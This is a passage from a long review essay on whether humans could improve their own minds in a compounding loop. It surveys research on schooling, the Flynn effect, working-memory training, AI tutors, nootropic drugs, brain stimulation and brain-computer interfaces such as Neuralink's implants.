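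Bostrom had already questioned enhancement through brain implants in *Superintelligence*. Implants carry substantial health risks, and eyes, ears and speech are hard to improve on for moving information in and out. The brain probably has other bottlenecks, so a faster connection might not make anyone think much better. People also couldn't simply download knowledge from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

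It is also doubtful that merging with AI would create a loop in which the human improves. A member of the 2014 reading group suggested that a team of people with ever better AI would have no upper limit to its intelligence, and another member replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Likewise, if a person with an implant gets smarter whenever its software improves, but her brain stays the same, it is the AI that is improving. Engelbart would still count that as a gain, but it wouldn't meet the stricter condition that the person's own thinking has to improve.

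### Three questions that divide the views

People disagree about whether humans have no improvement loop or have always had one, and about whether a biological loop would be slow or could be strong. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a mind. Most of the rest is over three questions that evidence can help answer.

The two views differ partly on how much each method adds to people's ability to make the next improvement. Chollet and Engelbart would expect large gains from better tools and training, while Benson-Tilsen expects them mainly from genes. If years of education made people much better at solving unfamiliar problems, there would be less reason to think a loop needs biological changes. The case for germline engineering would be much weaker if polygenic scores predicted test results but not research ability.

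Both views also depend on how long each turn of the loop takes. A new programming tool can help its inventors within weeks, but an enhanced embryo needs decades to grow into someone who can help. Pearce's hopes depend on gene editing in adults being fast and effective, and Bostrom's mild conclusion about embryo selection could change if laboratories learned to fit several generations into a few years.

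The last question is whether the gains compound. Yudkowsky calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Suppose a method adds 10 IQ points in its first generation. If every later gain is the same size, the total after five generations is 50. If each gain is 20% larger than the one before, because smarter researchers keep improving the method, the total is about 74. If each gain is half the one before, the total is about 19.

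Only the total of 74 clearly involves a self-improvement loop. A steady 10 points per generation could come from repeating the same procedure, with no help from the people it had improved. For example, farmers have greatly increased the milk yield of dairy cows by selective breeding, using methods that the cows did nothing to improve.

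## How much education and training improve a researcher

Education is the only method of raising thinking ability that most people have tried, and it is the most studied. The main difficulty in measuring its effect is that more able pupils tend to stay in school longer. Simply comparing graduates with people who left at 16 would therefore count differences that existed beforehand as effects of schooling.

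### What a year of school adds

*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates, covering 615,812 people, from studies that use three ways around this problem. Some studies compared adults who had the same test scores when young but different amounts of later education, and found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points per extra year. Others looked at laws that made pupils stay in school longer, and found about 2.1 points. The largest estimate, 5.2 points, came from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart.

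Norway provided one of the best natural experiments on whether schooling raises intelligence. Between 1955 and 1972, it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with different areas making the change at different times. Young men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, so economists could compare those who had to stay in school longer with those who could still leave. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*.

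These figures are better evidence about children than about researchers. The cut-off studies mostly tested children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. Changes in the school leaving age mainly affect pupils who would otherwise have left as soon as they could, few of whom were likely to become scientists. The studies of adults are the most relevant because they include university, but they also give the smallest estimate, and even that may be too high. Early tests are imperfect, so two people with the same score may already have differed in ability, and the abler one may have stayed in education longer for that reason. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether higher education raises intelligence at all, and reports a smaller effect after allowing for unreliable tests.

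It is also unclear what kind of ability improves. In the cut-off studies, a year of school added about 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, but only 3.8 on other tests. The gain on other tests suggests that pupils learn more than the content of their lessons, but *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* raises the possibility that they do better on reasoning puzzles because they have picked up good test-taking strategies. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis looked at separate tests and not at general intelligence, the common factor behind performance on all of them. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tested whether education improves general intelligence or specific skills, and found that the gains were in specific skills.

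Ritchie and Tucker-Drob consider education the most "consistent, robust, and durable method" anyone has found for raising intelligence. But they suspect that the benefit of each extra year shrinks and eventually levels off, though no rigorous study has tested this. They also knew of no study of whether the IQ points people gain from schooling improve their work. Another year at university might add about one point, but it would take up a year of a research career that might last forty, and nobody knows whether the gain would make up for the lost year.

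IQ tests also don't measure most of what scientists get from their education. A doctorate in chemistry may not raise a student's score on number series, but she couldn't do chemistry research without what it taught her. Training therefore makes a researcher much more capable, but a self-improvement loop depends on how much that training improves from one generation to the next.

### A century of rising scores

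IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The average gain was about three points per decade, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. Average scores don't show the rise because test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test. If the gains had continued at that rate for a hundred years, someone who scores 100 today would score about 130 by the standards of a century ago, in the top 2 or 3%.

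Hardly anyone thinks that half the population now reasons as well as the top few per cent of an earlier generation did. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that higher scores don't make younger generations smarter in practice, and notes that abstract reasoning and vocabulary have improved while rote calculation has got worse. People may have become more used to the kind of thinking that leads to high test scores.

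The rise has also stopped in some places. One review found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. In Norway, conscripts' arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply in the mid-1990s. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes several possible reasons, including reliance on digital tools for arithmetic, outdated words in the vocabulary tests and changes in how the tests work. If outdated words can make a generation look less intelligent, other features of the tests may have inflated the earlier gains.

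The Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations, is a poor example of compounding human self-improvement. Better-educated parents and teachers could have raised cleverer children, who then did the same, but if each generation had been getting better at improving the next, the gains should have tended to grow. Instead they sped up and slowed down at different times, then reversed in several countries with well-educated populations and good schools.

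### Repairing a deficit

Better nutrition and lower exposure to lead both protect children's brains, and they are among the suggested causes of the Flynn effect. The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones essential to a developing brain, and a severe shortage during pregnancy can leave a child with a permanent intellectual disability. People in severely deficient areas have typically scored roughly ten IQ points lower than people in well-supplied ones, a gap that iodised salt can largely prevent for a few cents per person a year. Lead usually does less damage to each child, perhaps a few points, but it reached a great many children when petrol and paint contained it.

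Removing lead and supplying iodine are among the cheapest ways to raise intelligence, but the gains are limited. Suppose lead exposure lowers the IQ of each child in a town by four points, and the damage is proportional to the exposure. Halving the exposure would raise the next children's IQ by two points, and halving it again would add one more, but the total gain would be four points even if all the lead were removed. Extra iodine doesn't help a child who already gets enough, and a large excess can harm the thyroid.

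Repairing a deficit can't make the most capable people more capable, but it can increase their number by letting children in poor or polluted places develop abilities they otherwise wouldn't.

### Training the mind directly

A quicker approach would be to train thinking ability directly. If an adult could raise her general intelligence with a few weeks of practice, she could immediately use the gain to design better exercises. Psychologists have mostly tried this with working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind for a few seconds, because people with better working memory also tend to reason better. In a typical exercise, the trainee sees a series of items and has to keep updating which ones she remembers.

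Working-memory training mostly improves performance on the exercises themselves. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 training studies, in which trainees improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more than the comparison group on tasks much like the ones they had practised. The gain was about 0.3 standard deviations on other tests of working memory, and less than 0.1 on average for verbal ability, nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic, which would be under 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

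Some researchers still dispute this last result, which concerns what psychologists call far transfer. *Are training and transfer effects of working memory updating training* cites a review by Au and colleagues that found evidence for it, and others that found no convincing evidence. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* argues against far transfer, citing a study that pooled the results of several meta-analyses. The training often totalled only about ten hours, far less than a year of school. But that was enough to produce large gains on the exercises themselves, so it seems unlikely that the trainees had practised too little to change.

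Unlike learning algebra, learning to keep track of a sequence of letters doesn't give a person a general method to use on new problems.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones had already studied the problem Chollet described, of students taking longer to reach the frontier, and called it the "burden of knowledge". As discoveries accumulate, newcomers have more to learn, so they have to study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need colleagues who know the rest. Jones found that, over time, American inventors were older at their first invention, stayed closer to one field and worked in larger teams.

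Suppose it takes six years to learn a field, and the knowledge a newcomer needs grows by 2% a year. After 35 years, training takes twelve years. If teaching then becomes twice as fast, training drops back to six years, but 35 years later it takes twelve again. Teaching would have to improve by 2% every year just to stop training from getting longer, so education could improve continually, with each improvement building on the last, and still not produce researchers any faster.

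The burden would be lighter if new theories replaced old ones, so that students could skip outdated material. *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes Jones's idea. A reader replied that students still learn Newton's mechanics, which is a very good approximation in simple conditions, and that anyone who proposes a new theory has to know the current one well enough to explain what is wrong with it. But a good theory can reduce how much people have to learn, as algebra does. The size of the burden depends on how often people find such simplifications, and economists who find that research productivity is falling suspect that there are too few.

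### Researchers nobody has trained

A society can also get more research done without improving anyone's mind, by finding able people who never became researchers. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, looked for them among 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Everyone in a given year attempted the same six problems, so their scores could be compared across countries.

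Each extra point in a contestant's score, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications later on. Gold medallists with a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best departments. Other sciences show a similar pattern. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) found in *Finding Young Einsteins* that science Olympiad medallists, who number only about 1,000 a year, win a tenth of the most prestigious science prizes.

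International Mathematical Olympiad contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule estimated that if contestants from all the poorer countries had matched those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers and earned 17% more citations. They could not tell how much of the gap came from worse universities and how much from people choosing better-paid careers. Some of the contestants who did not become mathematicians may be doing valuable work elsewhere.

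A larger loss probably happens earlier, among children who never hear of the Olympiad. About 90% of young people live in developing economies, according to an IMF article (2025). Rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but win 64% of the gold medals. If the rest of the world had gold-medal talent at the same rate as rich countries, there would be about four times as many people with it. This estimate is very rough, partly because each country can send only six contestants, which favours small rich countries over large poor ones. But even a much smaller increase would be worth having.

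Finding gifted students does not guarantee that they will learn. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) ran a trial with 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries, comparing an 18-week online course in advanced combinatorics with a book and a study plan. Being offered the course raised final exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations. About half of those offered it barely took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. For that 15%, the estimated gain was 0.66 standard deviations.

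A search for talent, like iodised salt, stops producing gains once it has reached everyone it can help. It could multiply the number of excellent researchers once, which might matter more in practice than giving each researcher a few more IQ points, but the best researchers would be no better than the best are now.

### AI tutors

Human tutoring raises pupils' results by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but it is expensive. Language models have made a kind of tutoring very cheap, and several groups have tested how much people learn from it.

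In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) studied 2,383 people preparing for questions from the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam. Each person took a test before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Those with an AI tutor gained about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about equally well overall, though the result for verbal questions alone was less clear. The cheapest AI tutor cost seven cents a session, while the going rate for a human tutor was $75 an hour. No group spent the hour practising alone, so it is hard to know how much the tutors added. It is also hard to know how long the gains lasted, because the second test came straight after the session.

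In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI that day, and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later figure is less certain. The average effect in 14 other experiments was 0.19 standard deviations. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller British trial in which expert tutors checked an AI's messages to pupils. Pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after this help, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone.

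Results from ordinary lessons are more modest. As with the gifted mathematicians, getting people to use good teaching was harder than offering it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from the website without the tutor. The typical pupil wrote to Khanmigo on only a third of practice days. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of a reading platform in which nearly half the pupils who were supposed to use it on their own never did.

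AI can also leave people knowing less. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI that gave them the solution if they typed "answer?". After the AI was removed, those who had used it did worse than those who had worked alone, and gave up more readily. Across all of that paper's trials, which included 1,222 people, the loss in unaided performance was about 0.42 standard deviations, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The review also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster.

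Students may remember less of their work when they use AI to do it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of people who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had just handed in, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. This may be partly because the group without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks.

How much AI helps people learn seems to depend largely on whether they ask it for an explanation or an answer. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who used AI to explain things were still ahead a week later, while those who had it write for them had lost their advantage. The students chose how to use it, so they may have differed in other ways. But Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) that controlled the kind of AI help students received. High school students with unrestricted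 access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam, and a version that only gave guidance prevented this drop in exam performance.

The evidence of losses over longer periods is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils whose homework marks rose after they took up AI while their closed-book exam marks fell. It also describes a study in which doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. Neither study was randomised, so other changes could be responsible.

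The most capable people may be less at risk from using AI in place of practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those who showed signs of doing this improved more slowly, except among those who had reached elite contests. Selection probably explains part of the exception, since these contests ban AI and people who have used it in place of practice tend not to qualify.

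Anyone who wants to measure human improvement should test people without their tools. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's results with AI help overestimated how well they would do alone.

### Education and the three conditions

Education modestly raises thinking ability, which meets one condition for an improvement loop. University has the smallest and most doubtful effect on IQ, and much of the remaining gain from education may be in specific skills. Education clearly meets the condition that the improved person can work on the next improvement, since educated people write textbooks, run trials of teaching methods and build AI tutors.

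Northcutt and colleagues think this could become what they call "recursive human self-improvement". They set three conditions: a teaching technology must make people more capable, more capable people must use it better, and better use must keep bringing further gains. Their experiment tested only the first condition. Agarwal and Gaule's trial slightly supports the second, because students who started stronger gained more from the course. Nobody has yet followed the same people through several rounds to see whether the gains continue.

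Even if they do, education only partly meets the condition that each gain adds to the last, because the next generation has to start from the beginning, with more to learn than its parents had.

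## What drugs and brain stimulation add

Schooling takes years, but a drug acts within hours on an adult who already has a doctorate, so a pharmacologist could in principle take one and work on a better one the same day. Most research on this idea uses drugs that doctors prescribe for other purposes. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Healthy people also take all three as nootropics, to improve their thinking. Electrical stimulation of the brain is newer, and researchers often combine it with practice at a mental task.

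### Tired brains and rested ones

Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during the day and makes people sleepy. The prescription drugs act mainly on dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals between brain cells and affect motivation and alertness. After a cell releases dopamine, a protein called a transporter carries it back in. Methylphenidate blocks this transporter, so the dopamine stays active for longer. Dextroamphetamine, the more potent form of amphetamine, also blocks the transporter and makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the transporter only weakly, but it also affects several other signalling chemicals. It is still unclear exactly how these drugs improve thinking.

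Extra dopamine may not help everyone. One theory is that its effect on thinking follows an upside-down U, so that performance is best at a moderate level and gets worse with too little or too much. People with ADHD tend to have low levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, so a stimulant can bring them closer to the best level, but it would push someone already at that level past it.

Tiredness makes a similar difference. The review *Sleep deprivation* describes an experiment in which 400 mg of modafinil significantly reduced the decline in people's working memory after 36 hours without sleep. Rested people gain less from stimulants and caffeine, and *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* raises the possibility that these drugs improve memory only by making people more alert. If so, they mostly repair a deficit, as iodised salt does. A scientist who takes modafinil after a sleepless night may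 do better than she would have without it, but still worse than after a good night's sleep. Repeated doses during a long period without sleep can also make people overconfident, so she may not notice that her work is worse.

### What healthy, rested people gain

Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, reviewed 24 studies of the drug. On simple tests, most studies found that it improved executive function, which includes planning and self-control. Only half found better attention, learning or memory, and a few found worse creative thinking. The benefits were more consistent on longer and more complicated tests. Battleday and Brem thought modafinil might deserve to be called the first well-validated cognitive-enhancing drug, but they did not estimate the average size of its effect.

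In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo. They expressed the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Drug | Studies | Average effect on all tasks | Tasks with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back an automatic response (0.27) |
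| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating the contents of working memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21, but possibly due to chance | None |

Another meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, found an average effect of 0.10 across 19 trials, close to the modafinil figure here.

On an IQ scale, the average effect of methylphenidate would be about 3 points and that of modafinil about 2, but this comparison is loose. Most of the tests measured memory, attention or self-control, and a person can do better on those without reasoning any better. The volunteers were also mostly in their twenties, and if their abilities varied less than those of the whole population, a standard deviation among them equals fewer than 15 IQ points. Any gain also ends when the drug wears off.

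Even these small effects may be overestimates. When a study tried several doses, Roberts and colleagues used the highest, and they preferred results from the hardest version of a task and from the time when the drug was at its peak. They also had to leave out 22 papers that did not report enough data, and many of those papers had found no effect.

### The knapsack experiment

Remembering a list of words is very different from doing research. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested the drugs on the knapsack problem, a puzzle that requires more planning. The player is given a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable selection that fits within a bag's weight limit.

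Suppose the bag can hold 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth $12, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth $9. The best choice is the two 5 kg items, which are worth $18 together. An obvious method is to start with the item worth the most per kilogram, but that gets only $12, because nothing else fits with the 6 kg item. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible selections, too many to try one by one, so the player needs a good method.

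Forty healthy adults visited the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they took an identical-looking capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Everyone took all four, in one of several randomly assigned orders, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, the volunteers attempted eight puzzles twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen displayed the total weight and value of the items they had chosen, so they did not have to keep the sums in their heads.

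The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt than on the placebo and moved items in or out of the bag about six more times. Their time on the easiest puzzles almost matched their placebo time on the hardest ones. Dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and seven moves, while modafinil's increases were small enough to be due to chance. But the extra work did not improve the results. People found the best selection in about half of their attempts, with no significant difference between the drugs and the placebo, and the average value of their selections was slightly lower on the drugs.

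Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of people's effort by how much value they gained per move. It fell on all three drugs, on average by about as much as it would if the puzzles were one and a half points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Extra moves could explain part of this drop, since anyone who takes more moves to reach the same bag gains less per move. But people's first full bag also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing less systematically from the start.

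The people who had gained the most per move on the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, and vice versa. If that is typical, stimulants could make the best researchers perform worse while helping weaker ones. However, this result is hard to trust because methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. The finding that effort rose and its quality fell is more convincing, although it comes from single, fairly high doses in people who did not normally take such drugs.

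The drugs did surprisingly badly on a complicated task, given that Battleday and Brem found modafinil most useful on complicated tests. Persistence may be enough on some of those tests, but someone who spends longer swapping items in and out of a knapsack at random is unlikely to find the best selection.

### Electrical stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current can change how readily the brain cells underneath fire, which might help people learn more from practice. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults did mental exercises with either a real or a sham current.

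The real current improved working memory by an extra 0.19 standard deviations. The extra gain was 0.42 on the tasks that people had practised and 0.13 on other working-memory tasks, though the 0.13 could be due to chance. Only nine trials had measured the practised tasks, so Wang and colleagues could not rule out that the two kinds of task benefited equally. They rated just one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias. Working-memory training without any current also improves practised tasks more than others.

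Brain stimulation results have replicated poorly. *Sex Does Matter!* cites a quantitative review that found no reliable benefit from single sessions, and another analysis that concluded that studies of tDCS and working memory had little or no value as evidence. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment, whose researchers had registered their plan in advance, in which stimulation did not improve visual working memory. They also cite large trials in which training helped people but adding a real current did not consistently increase the benefit. Newer results are mixed. *Multisession transcranial direct current stimulation and memory-associated cognitive functions* reports gains in young adults' memory span after repeated sessions, but no significant gain in repeating digits backwards, a common test of working memory.

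One of the more encouraging recent trials used a different method, random noise stimulation, in which the current fluctuates rapidly. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) had 72 young adults learn unfamiliar arithmetic for 30 minutes a day over five days. The participants solved some problems with a procedure and memorised the answers to others. A third received the current over the prefrontal cortex, which people use for effortful reasoning, a third received it further back, and the rest received sham stimulation.

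People who received prefrontal stimulation solved the problems that needed a procedure faster than the sham group. At the start, their estimated advantage was about half a second on answers that took the sham group about three seconds. This advantage seemed to shrink from day to day, though the trend was not quite statistically significant. The stimulation may therefore have helped people improve sooner without raising the speed they could eventually reach. It did not reliably help them memorise answers, although it had in an earlier study.

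The benefit went mainly to people whose frontal and parietal brain regions were less well connected to begin with, a pattern otherwise associated with slower learning. This is useful for education but less useful for a self-improvement loop, which depends on making capable researchers more capable. Zacharopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that working memory improved, and nobody yet knows how long the gain in speed lasts.

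### Why a fast dose does not make a fast loop

Drugs and brain stimulation improve a mind faster than any other method. Most of the drug studies tested people 90 to 150 minutes after a dose, and the arithmetic trial took a week. An improved researcher could be back at work almost immediately, but to complete a turn of the loop she would have to produce another improvement that added to the one she already had.

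A pill's effect on the user's ability to think is gone by the next day, though she keeps anything she learned in the meantime. A larger dose could exceed the best one, and Scientific American's *A Safe Drug to Boost Brainpower* notes that some people build up a tolerance to Ritalin. Adding a second stimulant that also raises dopamine has the same problem as taking more of the first. Even Pearce accepts that the benefits of drugs do not accumulate.

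Developing a better drug is also slow, because a new medicine typically needs ten years or more of laboratory work and clinical trials. If a stimulant made everyone on a ten-year project 3% more productive, they would finish about three and a half months early. The actual saving would be smaller, because trial staff spend much of their time waiting to see what happens to the volunteers, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait. Each turn of a loop that relied on drugs would therefore take about a decade and bring a gain of a few per cent at best.

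There is also little commercial reason to try. In the University of Oxford's *Review of ‘smart drug’ shows modafinil does enhance cognition* (2015), the psychiatrist Guy Goodwin says that modafinil will not get a licence for use by healthy people, because drug regulators do not cover enhancement. Scientists have drunk coffee for centuries, and methylphenidate has existed since the 1940s and modafinil since the 1970s, but nobody has used the extra alertness to invent a much stronger nootropic.

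Stimulation is easier to modify than a drug, since a laboratory can move the electrodes or change the current in a day. Finding out whether the change helped is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations between two groups, an experimenter needs more than 400 people in each, and the arithmetic trial had 24 people. Someone who adjusted her own device every week could not reliably tell improvements from ordinary good days.

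### Why evolution has not already done it

Evolution gives a more general reason to doubt that a simple drug could make healthy people much smarter. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg turned the idea behind Algernon's law into a test for any proposed enhancement, and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated it in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. The test is to ask why people have not already evolved the change if it would be beneficial. The brain makes its own dopamine and transporters, so mutations that raised dopamine levels have probably arisen many times. If a permanent increase had made our ancestors more successful, it probably would have spread.

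Bostrom and colleagues reply that some of the old trade-offs have changed. Methylphenidate and amphetamine can help people concentrate for a long time, while making them less aware of their surroundings. That was dangerous when a predator might be nearby, but is much less so for someone reading a spreadsheet. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about caffeine and modafinil, which let people stay awake for longer. Sleep has important functions besides saving energy, and nobody understands them well enough to know what people lose by cutting it short.

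Natural selection also has limits. A mutation that improves an animal's reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 of the population to half of it, which for humans is roughly a quarter of a million years. No animal could have evolved a silicon chip, and some other improvements might need several mutations that are harmful on their own and useful only in combination. Natural selection would tend to remove each of these mutations before the others arrived, whereas a genetic engineer could make all the changes at once.

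Bostrom and colleagues add that people value some things natural selection does not favour, such as contraceptives. But they advise people to be wary of an enhancement if they cannot identify its evolutionary disadvantage, because that disadvantage might turn out to be a serious side effect.

These replies help the case for some methods more than others. A drug that only turns one of the brain's own signals up or down has an effect that evolution could easily have produced, so it probably has a drawback. Bostrom and colleagues regard their test as a supplement to clinical trials, but the trials so far are consistent with it, showing small gains and some signs of less creative or less systematic thinking. The argument is weaker against changing many genes at once, and weaker still against implanting electronics.

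## What brain-computer interfaces add

Evolution could not have produced a silicon chip, so a brain-computer interface might do things for a mind that no drug or mutation can. But today's implants mainly carry signals out of the brain, to help paralysed people do what others do with their hands and voices.

### From neurons to a cursor or a sentence

A spinal injury can stop the brain's signals from reaching the hand, but the motor cortex, which controls movement, goes on producing them. When a paralysed woman tries to move her hand to the right, many neurons there change how often they fire. An implant can use these changes to move a cursor:

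1. Electrodes in the cortex pick up brief voltage spikes from nearby neurons. Neuralink's implant has more than 1,000 electrodes, on threads thinner than a human hair.
2. A chip detects the spikes and sends the data to a computer.
3. The user imagines certain movements while software learns which patterns of spikes go with each one. The investment firm Social Capital puts this calibration at about 20 minutes.
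4. The software, known as a decoder, then works out the intended movement from new spikes and moves the cursor dozens of times a second. The user watches the cursor and corrects its course.

A single neuron's firing is an unreliable sign of which way the woman is trying to move. Suppose a neuron fires 30 times a second when she tries to move right and 5 times a second when she tries to move left. In a twentieth of a second, it will typically fire once or twice in the first case and not at all in the second, but chance could easily reverse this. The decoder therefore combines evidence from many neurons.

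The recorded signals also change over time, so users have to recalibrate. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that recalibration took participants in Neuralink's trials about 55 minutes a week. The company then trained software on more than 50,000 hours of their recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some participants now need ten minutes a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

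To decode speech, surgeons place the electrodes in brain areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw. The user tries to say a sentence, and the decoder estimates which speech sound she is attempting at each moment. It may be unable to tell "bat" from "pat", so a language model uses the rest of the sentence to choose the more likely word. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a single system trained to turn brain signals directly into sentences. It got 10.22% of words wrong, compared with 24.69% for the previous system of this kind.

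### Counting bits per second

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of eight options takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Neuralink measures cursor control with a grid, on which the user has to click one target square after another. The usual formula for such tasks is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

where N is the number of squares, C is the number of correct clicks, W is the number of wrong ones and t is the time in seconds. Each wrong click cancels a correct one, because someone typing would have to undo the mistake. The formula leaves out one square to stand for the delete key.

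On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct click counts as log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits. A user who makes 62 correct clicks and two wrong ones in a minute scores 9.8 bits per second. The same clicks on a grid of four squares would score about 1.6 bits per second.

Three people with earlier implants scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second in a 2017 study, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and later 8.0, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). In October 2026, Neuralink announced that participant P15 had reached 11.32, up from the company's previous record of 10.39.

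According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink puts the typical rate for able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second. P15 is somewhat faster than that at this task, which is a great achievement for someone who controls the cursor by thought alone. But a healthy person who matched P15 would click squares only 13% to 42% faster, too small a gain to justify brain surgery. The comparison also depends on the task. Mouse users averaged only about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second on another pointing test, in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

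On 28 October 2026 Neuralink released results from a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. In the first week with the implant, the participant produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with 5.8% of the words wrong. At five letters a word and roughly one bit a letter (English letters are easy to predict), that is about six bits per second. The Chinese writer 老孙去也 (2026) notes in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that it is unclear whether 75 was the average or the peak, and whether the participant chose the sentences.

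University groups had already reached similar speeds. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported 62 words a minute with 23.8% of the words wrong, and one at the University of California, San Francisco reported 78. A man with ALS has used an implant from the University of California, Davis at home for 19 months. He has produced more than 180,000 sentences with it and works full time, as Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. His long-term use is better evidence that an implant can change someone's life than high speed in the first week.

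### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

Paradromics, another implant company, reports rates above 200 bits per second in two sheep, around twenty times Neuralink's record. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025, *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*) played the sheep rapid sequences of tones while recording from the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Software then guessed each tone's pitch from the activity 10 to 60 milliseconds after the tone began.

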